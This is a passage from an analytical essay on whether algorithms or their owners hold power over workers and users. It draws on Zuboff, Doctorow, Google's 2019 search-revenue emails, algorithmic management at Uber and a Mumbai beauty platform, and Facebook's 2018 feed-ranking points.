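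### Change the owner, or change the system

Two thought experiments help to show whether an algorithm holds power, without settling whether software has a will. In the first, the system stays the same and passes to a new owner with different wishes but the same controls, such as the power to set targets and order repairs. If the results move towards the new owner's wishes, the owner has the power. In the second, the owner and her wishes stay the same, and a different system built for the same purpose replaces the old one. If the results hardly change, the old system was an instrument. If they do change, it was deciding something that the owner had not.

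Suppose that a cooperative of couriers buys Ladle and drops the rule that closes three accounts every Sunday. Separately, suppose that Ladle replaces its model with one that takes hills into account. There are four combinations:

| Owner | Model | Accounts closed in four weeks | Who loses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present owner | Ignores hills | 12 | Mostly couriers who work uphill |
| Present owner | Includes hills | 12 | Couriers from all over the city |
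| Cooperative | Ignores hills | 0 | Nobody |
| Cooperative | Includes hills | 0 | Nobody |

The owner decides how many accounts to close, and the model determines which ones, but only while the owner keeps the rule. It would therefore be misleading to say that the software holds a fixed share of the power, since it selects three people only because the owner has decided that three must go.

The answer can also be mixed because it changes over time. In its first week, the cooperative would have the old staff and data and a contract with the old supplier, so results would look much as they did before. A year later they might look quite different. If the cooperative's only control over the software were to switch it off, it would have formal authority but little real authority, and the results would depend on the system for much longer. Real sales, such as Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in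 2022, resemble the first experiment, though a new owner often replaces staff and software too.

Perhaps neither change would make a lasting difference. The cooperative might drop the Sunday rule, lose customers to faster rivals and bring it back. A new model might still rank the same slow couriers last because every firm in the city aims for the same delivery times. In that case, neither the owner nor the software would have much power over the result, as the competition view holds.

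### Why power is not a fixed sum

A gain in power for AI or its owners is not always a loss for others, though people who ask whether power has moved to one or the other often assume it is. Bales shows that one side must lose when the other gains domination, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but that both can gain the power to do things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and so may the patients who recover. A simple argument for human disempowerment is therefore invalid. The argument is that AI systems will gain the power to do things, that one side's power over another is the other's loss, and that people must therefore lose, but "power" changes meaning between the first premise and the second.

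Bales gives two reasons why people may lose anyway. First, an actor may gain power by acquiring something scarce, such as land or money. Second, using power changes the world everyone else has to live in, as when someone poisons a forest and leaves later generations without it.

Algorithms in delivery work can benefit everyone involved or help one courier at another's expense. If Ladle's model predicts traffic better, couriers waste less time, customers eat sooner and the owner earns more. Foodinho's delivery slots were scarce, so when one courier's score gave them first choice of a busy Friday evening, another courier had one fewer slot to choose from.

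## Surveillance capitalism and enshittification: the case that owners gain

Foodinho had somebody to deliver the meals whichever courier won the busy Friday slot. Two well-known theories explain why the owners of such systems gain. Shoshana Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School, thinks that firms have learned to predict and steer what people do. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner for digital rights, thinks that firms have trapped their customers and can now treat them badly without losing them. Both theories support the view that power moves to owners, but they depend on different factual claims.

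### Zuboff: predict behaviour, then shape it

Zuboff set out her theory in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her definition, reproduced in a course handout from Université Paris 1, firms claim human experience as free raw material and turn it into data about behaviour. Some of the data improves the service, as when a search engine uses people's clicks to rank results better. Zuboff calls the rest behavioural surplus.

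Firms then use machine learning to turn the surplus into what she calls prediction products, estimates of what a person will do. They sell these to other businesses, above all advertisers. Buyers prefer accurate predictions, so the sellers compete on accuracy, and a firm can make a prediction more accurate by influencing the behaviour it predicted. One of Zuboff's examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game whose players walk around real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses paid to become locations in the game, and the price depended on how many players turned up.

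In an invented example, a café pays the maker of such a game €1 for each visitor. If the firm picks 1,000 local players at random, 10 of them will visit the café that day. If it uses its data to pick the 1,000 likeliest to visit, 40 will, but they would have come without the game. If the firm then places a rare creature beside the door and 90 of those players come, the extra 50 are there because of the firm. The firm can know a great deal about people from its data, but here it directs them only by placing the creature.

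Zuboff calls the power to direct people "instrumentarian" and the network of devices through which firms exercise it "Big Other". She describes Big Other as a puppet in *All-seeing glass eye*, an extract from her book published by Outlook Business. In an article in New Labor Forum, she wrote that "the economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet" (Zuboff, 2019).

Zuboff's puppet master is a way of making money that she refuses to identify with any one corporation, though readers often take it to be the firm. This brings her nearer to the competition view than her reputation suggests, since firms that compete for the same revenue have to follow the logic they impose on everyone else. She still belongs with the owner-power view because she calls the development a coup from above, which implies that some people carry it out and profit from it.

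### Doctorow: customers who cannot leave

Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" in 2022 to describe how online platforms get worse, and expanded the idea in *Enshittification* (2025). A platform first spends money to please its users, until they depend on it. It then shifts some of the benefit from them to business customers, such as advertisers and sellers, until those customers depend on it too. Finally, it takes from both groups and keeps the proceeds. By his account, Facebook began by showing people what their friends had posted, then filled the feed with publishers' articles and cheap, well-targeted advertisements, and later charged the publishers and advertisers more for less.

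Doctorow argues that platforms got worse as four restraints on them weakened: competitors, regulators, interoperability and their own workers. Greed cannot explain the change, because the firms were presumably just as greedy at the start. Interoperability means that one firm's product works with another's, so someone who moves to a new messaging service, for example, can still write to friends on the old one. Skilled engineers restrained their employers because they were hard to replace and could refuse to build something they were ashamed of.

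Doctorow argues in prose, but a line of algebra shows how the restraints fit together. Let *v* be what a user gets from the platform, *a* what the best alternative would give her, and *s* what it would cost her to switch. She stays as long as

*v* ≥ *a* − *s*

Suppose a user's best alternative to a platform is worth *a* = 7 to her, and she would lose *s* = 4 by switching. If the platform used to give her 10, it can cut that to 3 before she leaves. A better competitor raises *a*. Interoperability lowers *s*, because she can move without losing touch with her friends. A regulator can forbid the platform to go below 5, for example, and engineers can decline to write the code that makes the cuts.

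Software matters in this theory because it makes the cuts easy to carry out and hard to see. A shopkeeper who wants to raise prices has to change the labels, but a platform can alter its fees, prices and rankings at any moment and for one customer at a time, a practice Doctorow calls twiddling. The owner of a feed could lower *v* slightly by adding a term to the ranking sum for how much somebody has paid to have the post seen, and the software would not need to understand the user to do this.

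### The search team and the money

In April 2024 the newsletter writer Ed Zitron accused Google of deliberately making its search engine worse, in *The Man Who Killed Google Search*. Doctorow repeated the accusation a day later in *The specific process by which Google enshittified its search* (2024). The evidence came from 2019 emails that the US Department of Justice had disclosed in its antitrust case, United States v. Google.

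The quarrel began on 1 February 2019, when Google's finance staff wanted the search team to raise its target for daily desktop users by about two million in the United States and one million in Germany. The increase was about 0.2 per cent of Google's target of 1.85 billion for all daily users. The finance staff wanted the search team's goal to match the sales staff's quotas. Shashi Thakur, who led much of the engineering, refused in a thread headed *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2023). He wrote that he had no way to fine-tune the number of users, whereas the advertising team could adjust a model to reach its revenue figure. He added that "there was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

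Nick Fox, Google's head of product for search, explained to his colleagues why the advertising team was frustrated. He compared Google to a factory, whose revenue is the price of its widgets times the quantity. The advertising team worked on the price, meaning the revenue from each search, and felt that the search team was doing too little about the number of searches. If people search 2 per cent less than planned, Google has to earn about 2 per cent more from each search to make up the difference.

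Thakur's difficulty was that a better search engine can reduce the number of searches. Someone who misspells "restaurant" searches once if the engine corrects the mistake and perhaps twice if it does not. He compared search to a shopping mall where the aim is frequent but quick visits, and expected quicker searches to bring more searches only in the long run. A draft company goal for 2019 was 2 per cent more commercial queries (searches by people looking to buy something). Thakur proposed promising growth by 2021 instead. A colleague then had the growth figures removed from the company-wide goals because she feared that they would leak and raise investors' expectations.

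On 5 February Jerry Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman, who ran Google's advertising business, declared a "code yellow", the company's term for an emergency that takes priority over other work. The message, Fisher and Dischler's *CONFIDENTIAL*, gave three reasons why search revenue was behind: queries were growing more slowly than forecast, particularly on desktop computers, possibly in part because of Google's own browser, Chrome; new advertising features were slightly late; and some groups of advertisers, such as car makers, were spending less. Dischler asked the recipients not to spread the message, because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

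Ben Gomes, the head of search, replied to Thakur and Fox the next day. He thought wanting more queries and users was right, but said the search team was "getting too close to the money". He suggested that the team help find out why queries were falling but not help with lost revenue, though he said he could be persuaded either way. Meanwhile, Google reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to the emergency, which lasted seven weeks, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

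When it ended, Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of advertising, wrote to Gomes that "heroic" engineering had rescued the revenue from each search, but that query numbers were still weak and called for drastic steps. Gomes drafted an angry reply and showed it to Fox and Thakur on 23 March. He wrote that Google could raise queries quite easily for a short time in ways that were bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction. He also warned that queries would be a "subtly bad" measure for deciding what to launch, even if everybody agreed to avoid such tactics. A team that has to show more queries will tend to drop an improvement that reduces them, even if nobody intends to harm users.

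Gomes testified that he didn't believe he had ever sent the draft. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), the two sides settled on a different measure, "semantic user needs", which groups similar queries together. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two queries but has one need, so an engine that answers her the first time scores no lower on the new measure. The Star reports that Gomes and Raghavan agreed on this in a meeting, but Gomes testified that he didn't know whether it came out of a meeting.

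The advertising side then turned to Chrome. Seven months earlier, Chrome had changed its address bar in a way that users liked but that reduced searches. In late April 2019, Google's managers discussed whether to undo the change in the thread *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2023). Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed the old version was worse for users. When a test brought it back, some people thought it was a bug. He asked to leave the address bar alone and offered other ways to increase searches, including two new kinds of search suggestion. He also conceded that, in hindsight, his team would probably not have launched the new version until they could offset the lost searches.

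On 3 May Dischler replied that this was not enough. He said that without more queries the sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter in a row and the share price would suffer. "How badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" he asked. He wondered whether to reconsider undoing the change, but he did not want Chrome's engineers to hear that the reason was advertising's need for revenue. The thread ends without a decision. About a year later Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of search.

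### Google's answer

Zitron suggested that a ranking update in March 2019 undid earlier work against spam in order to bring queries back. Google replied through Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, that this was baseless speculation and that the update, like all its core updates, was meant to improve results. It repeated that its advertising systems do not affect the unpaid results. It also pointed to testimony in which Gomes said that Google had no way of growing queries directly except by doing a better job, and that he could never imagine turning off spelling correction. Dischler had testified that the search team took no data from the advertising team for its rankings.

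Google has the stronger argument about the March update. Zitron admitted in his first article that he was guessing. In *In Response To Google* he added an analysis by the software company Sistrix, which found that 75 per cent of the sites that gained from the update had lost from updates in 2018. That would happen whether Google had weakened its protections to make money or corrected earlier mistakes.

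Google's other point, that no signal passes from its advertising system to the ranking of unpaid results, does not answer Zitron's main complaint. He says that advertising executives pressed the people in charge of search and Chrome, and they did. Dischler wrote in his last email that the search team was working with his to hurry out a new mobile layout that would be very good for revenue. Google could keep the two systems separate while their managers bargained over what to launch.

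The Chrome thread is the best evidence for the owner-power view. Managers knew which version users preferred and how much it reduced searches, and several of them could have ordered either one. Gomes's famous phrase about money is weaker evidence because he was expressing a worry, and he says Google would never have done the worst things on his list.

### Whether the algorithms have to work

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, reviewed Zuboff's book in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019). He objected that ordinary capitalism already explains what she presents as a new economic logic. Firms pursue profit and market position by any available means, including collecting data. He argued that it is circular to say that firms watch people because surveillance capitalism requires it. The Google dispute supports his view. Dischler wanted more queries because of a quota, investors'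 expectations and the share price, and a manager selling soap could have given the same reasons. Someone defending Zuboff could answer that few soap makers can take a feature away from a small group of customers and measure what they do next, as Google did with the address bar, but this shows a new method, while Morozov's objection is about motives.

Doctorow criticised Zuboff in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), two years before he coined "enshittification". He thinks she believes too much of what technology firms tell their advertisers. He argues that much of what looks like persuasion is finding people who were already interested, lying to people, or being the one place where most people look. In the café example, the firm would bill the café for all 90 visitors, and it has no reason to mention that 40 were coming anyway. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at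 Virginia Tech, named this general habit "criti-hype", in which critics accept an industry's boasts about its products but call the products terrifying instead of wonderful.

The search team's troubles support this criticism. If Google could have shaped behaviour at will in 2019, it could easily have gained three million more daily users, but Thakur had no way to produce them. Gomes could have made people search twice by letting the first search fail, which takes no insight into anyone's mind. The advertising team had finer control, but only over what Google charged and displayed. Fox wrote that the team's methods had led to strong revenue and to two and a half screens of advertisements on some mobile searches. This shows that a firm can gain at its users' expense without being good at persuasion, though not that targeted advertising fails to persuade.

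Zuboff's theory therefore depends on algorithms that work very well, while Doctorow's requires only that customers find it hard to leave. If algorithms turned out to be poor at predicting and influencing behaviour, little would remain of instrumentarian power, but a platform with trapped users could keep getting worse even with crude software. As a remedy, Zuboff would restrict the collection of behavioural data and the trade in predictions, whereas Doctorow would make platforms easier to leave.

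Google is a difficult case for Doctorow's theory because people can try another search engine without abandoning their friends, so *s* appears to be close to zero. Google says that it holds about 90 per cent of the market because its product is better, which would mean that *a* is low and users are not trapped. But its conduct in Europe suggests that switching was harder than it looks. In 2019 the company was preparing for a screen on new Android phones in the European Union that would ask people to choose a search engine. Gomes believed that Google had the best search in every EU country, yet Google's staff modelled a loss of revenue from the screen. If users had stayed purely for the quality, asking them to choose should have cost the company very little.

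The same plans included better search features for France and Germany, such as exclusive football highlights during matches. This seems to fit Doctorow's prediction that a firm will treat its users better when they can leave more easily. Gomes disputed that in court, saying that the changes were small for a team of thousands of engineers and that most would have come anyway, only later. Even on his account, the prospect of losing users brought the improvements sooner.

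### What would count against the owners' gain

Both theories would be in doubt if owners were often harmed by systems they could not correct. The harm would have to be one the owner cares about, such as lower profit or the loss of users it wants to keep. The owner would also have to know about the harm, or at least be looking for it, and try seriously to stop it. Despite being willing to spend a good deal, the owner would have to fail and have no option left except to switch the system off.

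Many corporate failures do not meet this standard. A firm that profits from hurting its users fits the owner-power view. So does a firm whose managers reject the remedy for a harm its own researchers found, as happened at Facebook. A firm that damages itself by putting this quarter's revenue ahead of next year's customers, as Gomes feared Google might, has still made its own choice, though a bad one.

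Google's weak query numbers in 2019 come closer to counting against the owner-power view. Google put some of its best engineers on the problem for seven weeks and still had too few queries in May. Yet Gomes had a list of measures that would have raised the number within days, and Sabharwal had one in Chrome that he could have ordered himself. They held back because the measures were bad for users and for their teams' morale, and likely to drive customers away later. The case would count against the owner-power view if Google had tried to improve search, known which results were poor and spent freely on fixing them, and the results had kept getting worse.

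## The algorithm as a manager's excuse

An antitrust case made public the emails in which Google's managers argued about search. Workers rarely get to read such exchanges about the software that manages them. When a pay rate or a rating rule changes, they may hear only that the system changed it. If a manager made the change, he is protecting his decision by pretending he had no control over it.

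### What an employer buys

Labour process theory, a tradition in the study of work that draws on Marx, starts from the observation that an employer who hires someone for eight hours buys their capacity to work, not a fixed amount of work. In those eight hours a courier might deliver thirty meals or twelve. Managers therefore try to control what workers do, in what order and how fast, and workers resist to save effort and to keep some autonomy and dignity. Moore and Joyce (2020), in *Black Box or Hidden Abode?*, point out that "scientific management", human relations and lean production each promised to solve the problem of control, and each met new resistance.

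A platform that pays by the delivery doesn't pay for a courier's idle time, but it still needs couriers to be in the right place and to accept orders they would rather refuse.

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, apply the theory to software. They use the economist Richard Edwards's idea that employers must direct, evaluate and discipline workers. Factories did much of this through machinery, such as an assembly line that set the pace, and offices did it through written rules. Kellogg and her co-authors argue that employers can use algorithms for each task in two ways, giving six mechanisms. The example below about Go-Jek, an Indonesian motorcycle-taxi platform, comes from Moore and Joyce. The others come from *Uber's 'Partner-Bosses'* by Rosenblat (2016), who studied Uber's drivers for nine months with Luke Stark.

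| Task | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restrict | Uber did not show drivers a passenger's destination or the likely earnings before they accepted |
| Direct | Recommend | Uber sent drivers alerts about high demand to draw them to an area |
| Evaluate | Record | Uber tracked cancellations, and in San Francisco in 2015 expected drivers to cancel no more than 5 per cent of trips |
| Evaluate | Rate | Passengers gave stars, and drivers had to keep a high average, such as 4.6 out of 5 |
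| Discipline | Replace | Uber could remove drivers who cancelled unprofitable trips |
| Discipline | Reward | Go-Jek paid a daily bonus only to drivers who met its minimum requirements |

Someone at each company chose these rules without deciding every result. Some Uber drivers hurried to an area where fares had risen, found that many others had done the same, and saw the higher fare disappear. No manager decided to cheat them that evening, but Uber had decided that drivers would bear the risk of a wasted journey.

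### Black box or hidden abode

In cybernetics, a black box is something whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings he cannot. Moore and Joyce think the phrase misleads people about platforms. Workers know how much work they have done and how much they were paid, and low pay and arbitrary bosses are much older than computers. The phrase also hides that employment is a two-way relationship, in which workers can turn a manager's system against him.

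Joyce saw this happen at a British car plant. Managers had fitted radio tags to the fork-lift trucks and recorded every pick-up and drop-off. Union stewards learned how the system worked and used its records to show that a staff cut had delayed deliveries of parts to the production line. The managers reorganised the stores again and added drivers. At a London housing office, stewards persuaded managers to add a "cancel" button wherever new software prompted staff to send a standard letter.

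Moore and Joyce prefer Marx's phrase "the hidden abode of production" to "black box". In *Capital*, the employer and the worker strike their bargain openly in the market, and Marx then follows them into the workplace to see how the employer makes a profit. An outsider can enter a hidden place, as Joyce did. A manager who calls his software a black box implies that nobody could explain its decisions, but if the workings are only hidden, somebody inside probably could.

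The systems at the car plant and the housing office did fairly simple things, and neither workplace was a platform. Donoghue argues in *Freedom under algorithms* that advanced algorithms are unpredictable by nature, and become more so as engineers make them better at coping with a changing world. He adds that people who work for a human manager can use everything they know about other people to guess what she will do, but that knowledge does not help them predict software. He compares people managed by software to a diner who keeps ordering the healthiest dish on the menu and gets something unrelated every time, so her choices no longer serve her ends.

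A worker's complaint that he cannot tell what will happen to him therefore fits either account. It may be that nobody can predict it, or that the firm can but keeps the information to itself.

### Alibis and laundering

A managerial alibi is the use of an algorithm to hide or disown a decision that managers made. Agency laundering is the wider practice of attributing morally questionable decisions to supposedly neutral technology so that the people behind them escape blame. Razavi Yekta (2024), in *The Flexibility Trap*, compares it to money laundering, which hides where money came from. Her example is a company that presents higher fares at busy times as just a response to demand, although people designed that response.

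Rosenblat describes how Uber's choice of words had a similar effect. Its 2015 contract with British drivers called them customers of the app. David Plouffe, a senior executive, publicly thanked a driver for "working on the platform" rather than for working for Uber. If Uber only connects people, a driver's bad week looks like bad luck rather than a result of Uber's decisions.

One warehouse worker described a cruder case to Moore. Managers had issued hand-worn scanners, supposedly to prevent mistakes, and staff came to believe that managers would use the data to decide who lost their jobs. She went into the manager's office during a night shift and found the spreadsheets, which did not match the dismissals. This is one person's secret testimony, and she may have missed other files. If she was right, the managers dismissed whoever they wanted and let everyone believe the choices were based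 on the scanner data.

### A rating rule in Mumbai

Sheetal, a 42-year-old beautician in Mumbai, paid 52,000 rupees for the training and equipment that a platform required. After about a year and a half, the app warned her that her average rating of 4.6 was below the new minimum of 4.75 out of 5. Two weeks later the platform blocked her account. A researcher who had been shadowing her went with her and other workers to the platform's office. The researcher's account, published in Bot Populi, changes all the names and calls the company "Beauticare".

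The minimum rating had been 4.5, and a worker who fell below it used to get a warning, three chances to retrain and 20 jobs in which to recover. Now she got two weeks. Most workers did not know that the average covered their last 100 ratings, with each new rating replacing the oldest. Sheetal's ratings added up to 460, and she needed 475, an average of 4.75. If the ratings that dropped out averaged 4.6, each five-star job added 0.4 to the total, so she needed 38 perfect ratings in a row. That is nearly three jobs a day for two weeks, if every customer rated her. Even perfect ratings on the 20 jobs allowed under the old procedure would have raised her average only to 4.68.

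Workers filled the office to ask why the minimum had changed. The managers repeatedly said, "This is out of our hands," and suggested that the change had come from above them through an algorithmic system.

The researcher later learned that the company had found a close correlation between workers' average ratings and a survey score it used to predict whether customers would stay. A model set the minimum rating based on that score. The company wanted faster growth and a more reliable customer base at the time, so the minimum went up.

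A model had therefore helped to produce the figure of 4.75, so the managers did not invent it. But the company, not the model, chose faster growth, two weeks instead of 20 jobs and retraining, and silence beforehand. If the model had recommended 4.7, Sheetal would still have been below the line. If the company had phased in the change over six months, many of the people between the two thresholds might have kept their jobs. The researcher calls the managers' explanation scapegoating, and for the company as a whole that seems right. The evidence is one person's fieldwork at a company that readers cannot identify, so they cannot check the company's side.

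The excuse kept workers from finding anyone who had to answer them, but it did not persuade them that the company was innocent. Many came to believe that platforms secretly lowered their ratings, a claim the researcher does not confirm.

### Uber's pay after 2023

When Uber came to Britain, the fare depended on time and distance, and the company took 20 per cent, later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Uber now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that it discloses only in part. Around the time of the change, passengers' fares disappeared from drivers' weekly reports. Uber also bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

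Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data protection law to obtain Uber's records on its drivers. The law entitles people in Britain to a copy of the data that a company holds on them, and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange made the requests for drivers who volunteered. The Oxford researchers combined the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber's files did not link payments to trips, so the team matched them by time of day. They could not use one year of data on Uber's share, from February 2022, because Uber had changed what it recorded as the fare.

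How much the drivers earned per hour depends on whether waiting counts as work. A British employment tribunal held that it does, but Uber pays only from the moment a driver accepts a trip. After adjusting for inflation, and before the drivers' costs, Binns and colleagues found these averages:

| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
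| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall therefore came from waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people, and one said it costs Uber nothing to have them all on the road at once.

Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of them were worse off. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, but by its own figures the drop is smaller, at about 8 per cent. Perhaps only the figures for all drivers are adjusted for inflation.

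Uber had said that its share of fares was stable, and the mean did stay at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent, and Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. The amount Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

These figures are consistent because Uber now takes a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. The average of the two percentages is still 25, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent. A driver who sees only a weekly average, which Uber began to provide around the end of 2024, would struggle to spot this. *FairFare* (2025), using data from 45 American drivers, puts the company's overall share across 76,625 rides at 30 per cent, though those rides go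 back to 2017 and span several pricing systems.

Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed, and drivers who volunteer for such a project may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The changes in Uber's share of each fare are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because the share was fixed before 2023.

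The researchers also tested how predictable pay was by training a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, and scoring its predictions for the next year. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, but one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024. Some of this is hard to interpret, because a model trained on 2019 also did well for 2024, at 0.83. Still, anyone with enough trips to study could have predicted pay under the new system quite well. This suggests that drivers' uncertainty came more from how little Uber let each of them see than from the nature of algorithms, which Donoghue blames.

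Beauticare's managers disowned a decision, whereas Uber's mainly hid the results of theirs. Perhaps nobody at Uber chose 29 per cent, or intended expensive trips to pay drivers less per minute, since two separate calculations could have produced both. But Uber could see the totals and change the formulas, and people at Uber decided what drivers could see and ask.

### Managers who have lost authority too

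Many managers have lost some of their authority under algorithmic systems, so the algorithm is not only an excuse for them. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that such systems can strengthen management as a whole while weakening individual managers. They cite a study of recruiters whose hiring software suggested good candidates but gave the recruiters too little control over its criteria. The recruiters ended up accepting its suggestions, and some lost the chance to develop their own strategies. Other research they cite found that senior managers were keen to bring AI into the work and middle managers less so.

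Jarrahi and colleagues also distinguish firms that build their own systems, as most platforms do, from ordinary employers, which often rent them. A manager whose firm rents a scoring tool may be unable to adjust it or find out how it works. He can claim more credibly than Uber's executives that he cannot explain a score, though his firm chose the supplier.

Some platforms have created jobs that carry a title but no power. A courier at the delivery firm Foodora in Berlin told Moore that couriers' main human contact was a "Rider Captain", who reminded them of policy changes and organised social events but had no authority over their work. Some captains eventually organised protests against the company.

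*Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with 17 managers who run these systems, including engineers, data scientists and operations staff. Between them, they had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described themselves as often a step behind the couriers, and one called it a game of cat and mouse. They discovered couriers' tricks "by chance", sometimes a week or two late, and usually from odd patterns in the data. Some couriers faked their location, and others turned down orders until the software raised the fee.

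The same interviews leave little doubt that people made the rules. One company capped the fee for any order at £45, so refusing an order could no longer raise its fee above that. One manager described penalties that rose from a message to a warning, a temporary block and then a permanent one, and a manager elsewhere said that lawyers vetted the process. Managers also decided when not to act. One recalled that around 2015 his company knew about a lot of fraud and "nobody cared about it" because the business was growing. During strikes, one platform stopped its engineers from releasing new code because it feared that newspapers would credit the strikers with any breakdown.

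Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit a loophole help the platform find and close it, and so test the system for free. If so, managers are not surprised for long, and each closed loophole leaves couriers with fewer options. The managers who agreed to talk may have had reasons to present themselves as honest people coping with cheats. But they also volunteered facts that undermine the excuse, since anyone who can cap a fee cannot plausibly say that the system alone sets it.

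### Who is making the excuse

An employee who says "It's out of our hands" may be telling the truth about their own authority even when the firm could change the decision. The manager at Beauticare's office probably could not have restored the old minimum or reopened an account, but somebody further up could have done both. The Uber Eats reviewers who read Umair Ayyub's reply could consider only five matters, so they too could truthfully have said that the rest was not up to them. The speaker's honesty therefore reveals little about who had the power in either case.

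If someone who blames the algorithm could have changed the outcome himself, he is making an excuse, as the warehouse managers may have done. If only someone else at the firm could have, he is telling the truth. But the firm has put people without authority between the workers and those who decide, and it still benefits from the false impression that nobody could have changed the outcome. Shop assistants have always been able to blame head office in the same way, but customers can write to the people there, whereas blaming "the system" suggests that there is nobody to write to.

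If nobody at a firm could have changed the outcome, "it's out of our hands" would be true of everyone there, and the case would support the loss-of-control view. Neither Beauticare nor Uber is such a case. The platform managers who kept discovering couriers' new tricks came closer, but they were struggling with the couriers more than with their own software, and they could usually respond with another rule.

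Workers at the counter cannot tell these situations apart because they hear the same words in each. The researcher in Mumbai needed months of interviews to find out who had raised the minimum, and the Oxford team needed 258 people's records to see what Uber was keeping. Neither could read what the managers wrote to one another before deciding.

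## Known harms and rejected fixes in Facebook's documents

Outsiders can read some of what Facebook's managers wrote to one another. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's Civic Integrity team, shared more than 1,300 internal documents with Congress and the press. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists those that the news site Gizmodo has published. Lawyers suing the company over harm to children have since obtained more.

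In many of these papers, staff describe a harm and propose a fix, and in a few they record why an executive rejected it. The papers therefore help show whether Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, was unable or unwilling to change its system. The collection is skewed toward evidence of harm, because Haugen chose it and much of it comes from people whose job was to look for harm. Executives' reasons appear mostly in their subordinates' notes.

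### The points of 2018

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less during 2017. They had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped that. Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, quotes a data scientist who later admitted that the teams who studied the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined." The teams suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends, and feared that people would eventually leave.

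In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He said that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to one another, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. Internal memos and training videos also gave falling engagement as a reason for the change, but he said less about this in public.

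Staff had a little over a month to decide how much each action should count. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to estimate how far each encouraged people to post again. They settled on these values:

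| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five words or so. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give different points for event replies, but otherwise the two accounts agree.)

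Facebook used the points to measure the feed's success and then arranged the feed to earn as many as possible. With the same invented predictions as before, and assuming that every comment is significant and no share has text, the post about the neighbour's garden scores 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.95 and the quarrel about parking permits scores 0.10 + 3.60 + 0.15 = 3.85. Even if only strangers respond to the quarrel, which reduces its points, and responses to the garden post come from friends and count in full, the quarrel still scores higher, 1.16 to 0.95.

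The survey results did not determine these values. Many users said they cared little about having their posts reshared, because the person resharing was talking to his own friends. Yet a reshare with a few words attached counted as much as a thoughtful comment.

Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day.

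### What staff found

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. One BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti's business depended on traffic from Facebook, so he had reasons to complain about any change that reduced it. But Facebook's own researchers found in November 2018 that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, and the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

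In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from 50 per cent negative posts to 80 per cent, and that the team attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they felt trapped. The complaints came from several countries and matched what the points system rewarded, though parties have an obvious interest in blaming someone else for their own negativity.

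Data scientists also found that falsehood, abuse and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. People tend to engage more with such content. Zuckerberg had written, in a post quoted in *Facebook news feed downranking integrity bug*, that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, even if they say afterwards that they didn't like it. Facebook used comments as a proxy for worthwhile conversation, and it counted angry comments the same as kind ones.

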